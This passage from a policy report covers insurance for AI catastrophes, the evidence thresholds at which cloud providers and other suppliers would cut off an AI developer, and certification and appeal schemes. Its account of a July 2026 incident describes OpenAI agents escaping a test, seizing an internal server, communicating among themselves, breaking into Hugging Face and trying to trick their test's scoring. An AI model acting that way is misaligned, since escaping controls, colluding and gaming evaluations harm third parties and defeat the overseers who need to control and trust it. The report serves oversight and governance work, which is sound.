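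The mutual would also not be fully independent of the developers it insures. Trout would bar developers from using a captive insurer, an option OpenAI has considered, but the members of a mutual with only five or six developers might also be reluctant to refuse cover to one of them, especially if the same standard would stop the others. Or they might be too willing to refuse, since stopping one member would remove a competitor. Public rules on when the mutual could refuse cover, and a right of appeal, would reduce both risks.

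### The 2026 blueprint

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a broader plan. Its authors include staff of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, as well as researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

Most of the plan concerns ordinary businesses that use AI agents. The length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future losses. Insurers would instead test systems repeatedly, share records of accidents, agree on safety standards and investigate each serious loss. Trout and colleagues think this could make policies worth billions of dollars available by 2030. They compare the plan with the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when insurers paid for tests of electrical equipment because it was causing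 fires.

According to the blueprint, private markets could, with difficulty, cover catastrophic losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, governments would provide most of the money. This is close to the $20 billion limit in the 2025 paper, although that limit is the most cover one company could buy, not the largest disaster the market could absorb. Under either estimate, private insurance would cover at most a few percent of a $1 trillion loss.

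An industry mutual and catastrophe bonds could add some money in between. Investors in catastrophe bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues expect little from these bonds, which supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They also describe a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of their co-authors, to increase punitive damages after a near miss. A court could then charge a developer for risking a catastrophe, before an actual one left it unable to pay.

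### What happened in nuclear power

American utilities in the 1950s didn't want to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers didn't want to cover a new technology that could cause enormous damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant operators to carry insurance and limits what they can owe. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of compensation:

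| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators together, after an accident | $13 billion |
| Third | The government | Congress would decide |

The second layer of nuclear insurance gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety. Divided among the country's 95 or so reactors, it comes to roughly $140 million per reactor. If six frontier AI developers shared a layer of the same size, each would owe more than $2 billion.

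The private insurers work through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds surcharges for problems its inspectors find. Trout reports that these surcharges match the ratings of the government regulator and the industry's own inspectors reasonably well. He also cites a 1981 study that calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report of 1975 had estimated one every 20,000 years. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is good evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger, but the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 may have influenced the 1981 premiums.

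The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns, but not claims by the public. It requires members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities founded after Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and the insurer uses the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. A utility that runs a plant badly therefore pays more, and its managers have to explain themselves to people who know the work and whose utilities would share the cost of an accident.

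This is the strongest precedent for insurers as overseers, but it doesn't show that insurance alone made nuclear plants safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects plants and can shut them down. Operators had carried compulsory insurance for more than 20 years before Three Mile Island, and the peer inspections began only after the accident. Utilities could also share safety lessons fairly easily because most had regional monopolies and didn't compete for customers. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, and their products change in months rather than decades.

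Copying the nuclear liability system could also weaken suppliers' reasons to act against a dangerous project. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier developers have exclusive liability for certain AI disasters, as nuclear operators do. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers could concentrate their cover on the developer. But victims could no longer sue a cloud provider that had ignored a warning about its customer. The developer could still sue the provider for mistakenly cutting off its service, unless the law also prevented that.

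### What happened in cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, and would reward customers who adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this mostly didn't happen. The market grew, but insurers did little to make their customers more secure.

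Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which showed whether a company had a defence but not whether it worked. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because they could not judge security well, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security might pay the same premium as before.

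Insurers also learned less from cyberattacks than officials had hoped. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because someone suing the company might obtain the record. Leaving this out reduced what the company might owe but made the next attack harder to prevent. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

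Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* judges insurers' record less harshly, crediting them with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. They probably did help, since some refused to cover companies without it. But cyberattacks also gave companies a reason to adopt it, so it is hard to know how much insurers contributed.

Trout argues that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, they paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums. This doesn't contradict Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can profit by charging enough across all its customers without knowing which are secure. Similarly, profitable AI insurance wouldn't prove that AI was getting safer.

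### Would AI be different?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and perhaps worse ones. Many AI accidents don't have to be reported, few insurers have staff who can examine a model, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. They also expect widely used models to cause losses for many policyholders at once. They think insurers may cope with risks that produce many visible accidents, such as those from self-driving cars, but not with the risk of an AI system helping someone carry out a biological attack.

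Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk would be hard, but argues that an insurer could still require particular safeguards before offering cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. He adds that a premium based only on the size of a developer's business could discourage the developer from expanding too fast. He also argues that a government agency would have the same trouble understanding the technology, because most of the experts work for developers.

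The first reply is the most convincing. An insurer with six customers and billions of dollars at risk could afford to send engineers to each of them, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't. But it would still need to know which safeguards to demand. A premium based on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size, so it might slow the industry without making any model safer. The comparison with government is fair on expertise, but a regulator doesn't lose customers when it asks difficult questions. Trout's single insurer would avoid that pressure too, though a mutual would have to answer to the developers that owned it.

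Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits directly. This doesn't rule out insurance, and Trout and colleagues also want compulsory reports of severe incidents. The two sides disagree more about whether insurance or government requirements should come first. Congress didn't pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting on cyber insurance. Trout acknowledges that private oversight could similarly discourage governments from developing their own AI expertise.

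### The government as the last insurer

Governments already bear much of the risk of a catastrophe, because they would have to help victims and might rescue important companies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. Airlines and builders that needed insurance couldn't operate normally until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could withdraw in a similar way after an AI disaster, and that about $100 billion of direct damage could then lead to several trillion dollars of lost output.

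If the government agreed in advance to cover the largest losses, it could charge developers for the promise. In the $1 trillion example, a fair premium for everything above the developer's own $100 billion would be:

0.001 × $900 billion = $900 million a year

The developer would then bear the full $1 billion average cost of the danger, including the $100 million it already faced. This would solve the limited-assets problem in principle, but the correct premium depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The premium should be $90 million if the probability is 0.01%, and $9 billion if it is 1%. The government would also need to lower the premium for a developer that reduced the danger, or the premium would give developers no incentive to do so.

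These premiums would take a thousand years to add up to $900 billion, so taxpayers would pay for most of the disaster, and the premium would work mainly as a tax on risk. Trout makes a similar point about disasters that could end humanity, since nobody would be left to file a claim.

One American precedent, the programme set up after 2001, subsidises terrorism cover, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The other, the nuclear scheme, has earned the government a modest net income. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures in return for its support and give insurers summary results from classified tests. The results would help insurers assess models such as Mythos, which most underwriters can't examine themselves. Sharing them would also make the government's testers an important source of warnings and give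 insurers a financial reason to respond.

### Audits and the law so far

A private insurer would need regular, detailed evidence about each developer's models. Independent audits could supply some of it, and California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An audit would help an insurer most if it described what the auditor tested, how the model performed and which problems remained. A certificate that a developer had followed its own safety plan would be much less useful, because the plan might be weak. The insurer would also need access to the full findings, which a developer could agree to share as a condition of cover.

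The quality of the auditors also matters. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms offer AI assurance in the United Kingdom, few if any of them accredited by the national body. An auditor loses little money directly if a model it approved later causes a disaster, but an insurer whose policy covered the disaster could lose billions. Such an insurer would therefore have a reason to reject poor audits.

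No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in claims, but that amount is meant for road accidents. The state's law on frontier developers, SB 53, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Without stronger liability, a law that made developers buy insurance might leave their insurers with little to pay out, and so little reason to oversee them.

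## How much evidence should be enough for a company to act

A cloud provider, chipmaker or insurer that receives a warning about a customer's AI model has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. It will probably act too late if it waits until the evidence is close to proof, but acting on every suspicion will wreck harmless projects and drive away its customers. The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom.

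### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a provider thinks there is a probability p that a customer's project is dangerous. A mistaken cutoff costs C, and a justified one averts harm worth L. The expected benefit of a cutoff is then p × L and its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

A provider that cares only about its own money counts only the share of the harm that it would bear itself, s. Its threshold is:

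p > C ÷ (C + sL)

As an illustration, let C be $3.75 billion, or three months of the $1.25 billion monthly rent that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. Let L be $100 billion and s be 1%. Nobody has measured L or s for a real project.

Society's threshold: 3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 100) = 3.6%, or about 4%

The provider's threshold: 3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 1) = 79%

If the evidence pointed to a one-in-five chance of disaster, society would want the cutoff, but the provider would keep the machines running. The gap depends mostly on s:

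| Share of the harm the provider bears | Probability at which it acts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

A law that made providers pay a tenth of the harm if they ignored a good warning would therefore greatly change their decisions. Making a cutoff cheaper would also help. If SpaceX could rent the machines to somebody else after a month, C would fall to $1.25 billion and SpaceX's threshold would fall to 56%.

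Even 79% is probably too low for a self-interested provider, because the rule includes the lost rent only when the warning is false, and the provider also loses it when the warning is true. If a cutoff always costs the provider $3.75 billion and a disaster would cost it only $1 billion, no probability is high enough to make it act. Society's threshold rises only from 3.6% to 3.75%.

### What the rule leaves out

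A provider can pause a customer's service instead of cutting it off. At the same rent, a week's pause costs about $290 million. If a week is long enough to find out whether the danger is real, and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, society's threshold for the pause is 0.3% and the provider's is 22%. Letting the customer save its work first lowers the cost further. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* gives the example of a training run that stops on its sixth day when the last saved copy is from the fourth, so the team may have to repeat two days of training.

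The rule also leaves out the effect of delay. More testing may make the provider more certain of the danger, but a later cutoff prevents less harm. Once someone has copied the model's weights to other machines, a cutoff may prevent almost none.

The harm from false alarms also accumulates. If a provider acted on many warnings that each had a 4% chance of being right, it would be wrong about 24 times in 25. Its customers would spread their work over more suppliers, and its own managers would stop taking warnings seriously.

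Finally, C differs between the firm and society. Much of the lost rent isn't a loss to society, because somebody else can use the chips. But the provider doesn't bear most of the losses of businesses that rely on its customer's model. If those losses brought society's cost to $10 billion, society's threshold would be 9%.

Few providers could estimate p reliably. Laws that require companies to act on information usually describe the necessary evidence in words rather than as a probability.

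### Four legal standards

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Protection for good faith | Remedy for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | Don't supply without any licence the rules require | None specific to a mistaken refusal | The supplier can resolve the doubt and resume; an applicant can appeal against a refused licence |
| US copyright law | A formal notice from the owner, or facts that make infringement apparent | Remove the material quickly or lose immunity from damages | The host isn't liable for removing it in good faith | The user can object, and the host restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues |
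| EU Digital Services Act, trusted flaggers | A notice from an organisation that a national regulator has approved | Decide on it with priority | Voluntary checks in good faith don't cost a platform its exemption from liability | The user gets reasons, an internal complaint and access to an outside dispute body; a careless flagger can lose its status |
| US bank reporting rules | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | Report to the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, normally within 30 days | The customer can't sue over the report | Very little, because the bank may not tell the customer |

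These laws generally require more evidence for actions that can do more harm. A bank's report does its customer little harm at first, so suspicion is enough. Refusing an export can end a business relationship, so the rules require more evidence. The decision rule gives the same result, since a lower C means a lower threshold.

However, a low threshold with strong protection produces many reports. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. A body that received warnings about a handful of frontier developers would get far fewer, but it would still need staff to read them.

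Under export law, officials may also infer that an exporter knew the facts if it deliberately avoided them, for example by leaving a warning unopened. A similar rule for AI would cover a provider that chooses not to ask what its largest customer is doing. But firms also need to know how to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that after the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips, a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence. Banks stopped lending to one Singapore provider while its chip supply was in doubt.

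Copyright law has the clearest procedure for correcting mistakes, but it depends on mistakes doing little harm, as when a video disappears for two weeks. A developer that lost its machines for that long could lose much more. A provider also can't tell whether a model is dangerous by looking at it, though it can often recognize a pirated film that way. Copyright notices are also often poor. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found that nearly 30% of the automated requests they examined were of questionable validity.

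The European system addresses that problem by establishing in advance whose notices get priority. To become a trusted flagger, an organisation must show expertise and independence from the platforms. The platform still decides for itself whether to act on a trusted flagger's notice.

The same European law already requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This would probably cover evidence that a customer was using a model to plan a biological attack, but it wouldn't clearly cover a model that could help with such an attack when nobody was yet suspected of planning one.

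### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The dates come mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
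| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents that are using an internal software server to communicate | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of the server, and repairs it | OpenAI's responders, and from 6 July JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents soon reach the internet again | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
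| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and ends their access | Hugging Face, though not whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals attacks on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI |
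| 20 July | The companies compare stolen login details and find the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |

The date of OpenAI's first contact is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. The later, more detailed written report puts it on 17 July.

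Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know which model was behind it and so had no way to know whom to warn. OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised behaviour two weeks before the break-in. It acknowledged in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the agents' communication at the time.

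Nobody has publicly reported that a cloud provider, chipmaker or insurer received a warning before the attack ended, or acted to stop it. JFrog received a warning on 6 July, but it was about a flaw in JFrog's software, and JFrog had no control over OpenAI's computing power.

Modal Labs, a New York cloud platform, was involved, apparently without realising it. The agents used a program that one of its customers had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) that nobody had compromised the platform itself, but he didn't say when Modal found out. According to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the customer's machine while stopping the attack. Hugging Face didn't say whether Modal helped.

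OpenAI also used outside cloud services for its research systems. According to the talk that Willison quotes, the systems the agents reached included Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys. There is no sign that Microsoft noticed. The agents were using OpenAI's own credentials, so their activity might have looked like an authorised customer's.

Insurers responded afterwards. In *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, Rosanes found no public sign that either company had made a claim. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) names MSIG and QBE among the insurers reviewing their policies.

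### Would a different standard have helped?

None of the four laws required suppliers to stop OpenAI's tests, so applying their standards to July is the author's own exercise. The alert of 27 June would easily have met the banks' standard of suspicion. A report to a public body that day would have given outsiders two weeks to ask questions before the break-in. By 5 July OpenAI had direct evidence that its agents had taken over a server. That evidence would probably have met the export standard for knowing that they might do something similar again.

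But OpenAI held that evidence, not its suppliers, so a rule requiring suppliers to act on what they knew would have achieved nothing. A copyright-style notice from Hugging Face would have failed too, because Hugging Face didn't know where to send it. The main problem in July was that the people with evidence didn't pass it on or couldn't connect it, so lowering the evidence threshold for suppliers alone would not have stopped the attack.

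OpenAI's repair also shows a danger of partial measures. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted testing on 7 July, but by just after midnight UTC agents had reached the internet again. The pause would have been more useful if OpenAI had worked out why the agents kept trying to escape before restarting the tests.

OpenAI has since adopted a much lower threshold for its own staff. They are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. This fits the decision rule, because pausing a test does little harm. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

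California's attorney general claims that OpenAI's response was still too slow two months later. He sued on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the complaint. It alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September, and that the run continued for two more hours even though OpenAI detected the escape within minutes. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and says every large developer faces such risks, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

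If the figure of 80 is right, a supplier that relied on public disclosures would have learned of a third of the incidents. To learn of the rest, it would need either a developer with a duty to report them or an outsider with enough access to find them.

### Independent replication

Even a good test will produce many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a laboratory's test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 15% chance of being dangerous.

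A second laboratory with the same accuracy then tests the flagged models:

| Laboratories that flag the model | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| One | 15% |
| Two | 77% |
| Three | 98% |

With the earlier illustrative costs, one result would be enough for society, but the provider would need three because two would fall just short of its 79% threshold.

This works only if the laboratories make different mistakes. If all three use the same flawed test, the second and third results add almost nothing. Replication may also confirm that a flaw exists without showing how serious it is. In the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. A second laboratory should therefore also assess what the flaw would let someone do that they couldn't do before.

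The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn with a developer's help. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

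Hugging Face had inferred from the logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. This matters for judging the danger because an agent that tries to deceive its evaluators is harder to test.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgements in drafting and editing.

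The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings. A supplier would particularly want to know that when deciding whether to trust a developer's promise to fix a problem. The investigation also took four weeks from the first visit to publication, which is much too long in an emergency.

### A body that certifies findings

A designated body could judge such reports so that suppliers don't have to. A laboratory would send its evidence to the body, which would check it and hear the developer's reply. The body could then certify what the model can do, how serious and how near the harm is, and how confident the body is in these findings. The certificate should expire unless someone renews it, because the developer may fix the problem.

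CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is an obvious candidate in the United States. But the same department imposed the controls on Fable 5, so a developer might doubt that CAISI would resist political pressure. A private organisation would be more independent of government but might depend on developers for access or money. A compulsory fee on all large developers would reduce that dependence, since no developer could punish the body by withdrawing its share.

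The body would need to see developers' unreleased models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that outside researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. They would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has begun a trial along these lines with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

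Voluntary access will probably fail when a developer has something to hide. A law could let the body demand access, or let suppliers treat a refusal as a reason to take the next step. It would also need to specify what happens if the body makes no finding. Some insurance policies that exclude state-backed cyberattacks depend on a named authority to identify the attacker, and it is unclear how they apply if the authority never does. A certifier could avoid this problem with a deadline, after which a supplier could rely on two independent laboratories.

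### Where researchers can send a flaw

A finding has to reach the right people before anyone can certify it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, based partly on how researchers report software bugs. Researchers would use a standard form. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

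Suppliers would benefit if the centre counted them among those affected by a flaw. A cloud company selling several developers' models would hear about a shared flaw once, in a form that its staff could compare with other reports. The software industry's custom of publishing flaws after a few weeks may not suit AI, because some dangerous abilities have no quick fix and the details could help attackers. So the centre would sometimes have to tell a supplier its conclusion without explaining how to reproduce the flaw.

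A shared channel might also have connected OpenAI and Hugging Face sooner. When the companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had sent that name to a confidential exchange that developers searched, OpenAI might have recognised its own server. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name, so the gain could have been days or only hours.

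Public incident databases help researchers count and compare incidents afterwards, but companies can't use them to share a confidential warning while there is still time to act. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), for example, is an AI-generated entry based on a news article.

### Graded responses, with appeal

A supplier could match its response to the evidence. The author devised the following scale from the four laws, the July timeline and the decision rule. The time limits are illustrative.

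| Evidence | Supplier's response | Review |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report from one named source | Acknowledge it, preserve records and ask the developer for an answer | The duty to keep the records ends after 30 days unless someone renews it |
| A second team confirms the result, or the developer refuses to answer | Tell the certifying body and stop adding capacity | The developer can reply to the body within a week |
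| A certified finding of serious danger | Pause the training run or model concerned for up to seven days, after saving its work | An independent panel hears an appeal within 72 hours |
| An attack in progress, or certified danger of imminent harm | Suspend the service at once | The panel reviews the suspension within 24 hours |
| A legal order after a hearing | Continue the suspension until the developer fixes the problem | The developer can appeal to a court |

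Preserving records places little burden on a company, so it should need little evidence before doing so. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, largely from logs it had recovered. Without those logs, an investigation would have had to rely much more on OpenAI.

Deadlines would prevent a warning from going unanswered. Microsoft took 50 days after a newspaper's allegation to disable services for an Israeli intelligence unit. That delay may be acceptable for stored recordings, but a developer could complete a third of a frontier training run in that time.

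Even a short suspension can do lasting damage, as Railway's eight-hour outage showed. The provider could avoid some of this damage by saving the customer's work first, unless a model is attacking somebody and the suspension can't wait.

The developer should normally receive the evidence before a pause so that it can point out mistakes. If it might use that time to copy the model elsewhere, the body could instead give its reasons immediately after the pause begins, as a judge may grant a temporary order before hearing the other side. The body shouldn't copy the secrecy of bank reports, because a developer can't appeal against evidence it never sees.

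A long suspension should also be harder to justify than a short one. At first, the developer can be required to show that an alert is false, as OpenAI's staff now must. After a week, the body should have to show that the danger is real. If it can't, the supplier should restore the service.

### Antitrust and liability

Suppliers that coordinate could break competition law. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny a developer computing power, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. All three compete with their customers in AI, which would make the accusation more plausible. It would be safer for each company to receive the same certified finding and decide on its own. If safety required them to act together, an order from a public authority would protect them better than a private agreement.

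Companies could use a certifying body to shut out competitors. In 1988 the US Supreme Court allowed an antitrust case against Allied Tube, a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company had helped pack a private fire-safety association's meeting with voters to keep the association's code from approving a rival's plastic conduit. A body that certifies AI projects as dangerous would need safeguards against such tactics, such as barring developers and their investors from voting on findings about competitors.

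Sharing information is easier to protect from antitrust liability than jointly refusing service. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging certain information about cyber threats. That exemption might have covered details of the July attack, but it doesn't clearly cover a laboratory's evidence that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon. Congress would therefore need to write a broader exemption for AI findings.

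Liability rules need to protect a supplier that honestly follows the procedure, which keeps the cost of a lawsuit out of C. They also need to make a supplier that ignores a certified finding pay for some of the resulting harm, which would raise s. Protection alone would make it easier for a company to act but would give it little reason to do so.

The developer would still bear the loss from an honest mistake. The fee that supported the certifying body could also pay for a public fund to cover part of a developer's losses from a wrongful suspension. Full compensation might invite exaggerated claims, but developers would have a strong reason to fight every finding if they got nothing. The fund could also recover money from anyone who knowingly submitted false evidence, just as copyright law allows damages for knowingly false notices.

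Researchers who test models in good faith also need legal protection. Testing a model's safeguards can breach a developer's terms of use, and a laboratory that publishes a damaging result might face a defamation claim. The protection should require researchers to handle evidence carefully, since posting working instructions for an attack would create some of the harm their report was meant to prevent.
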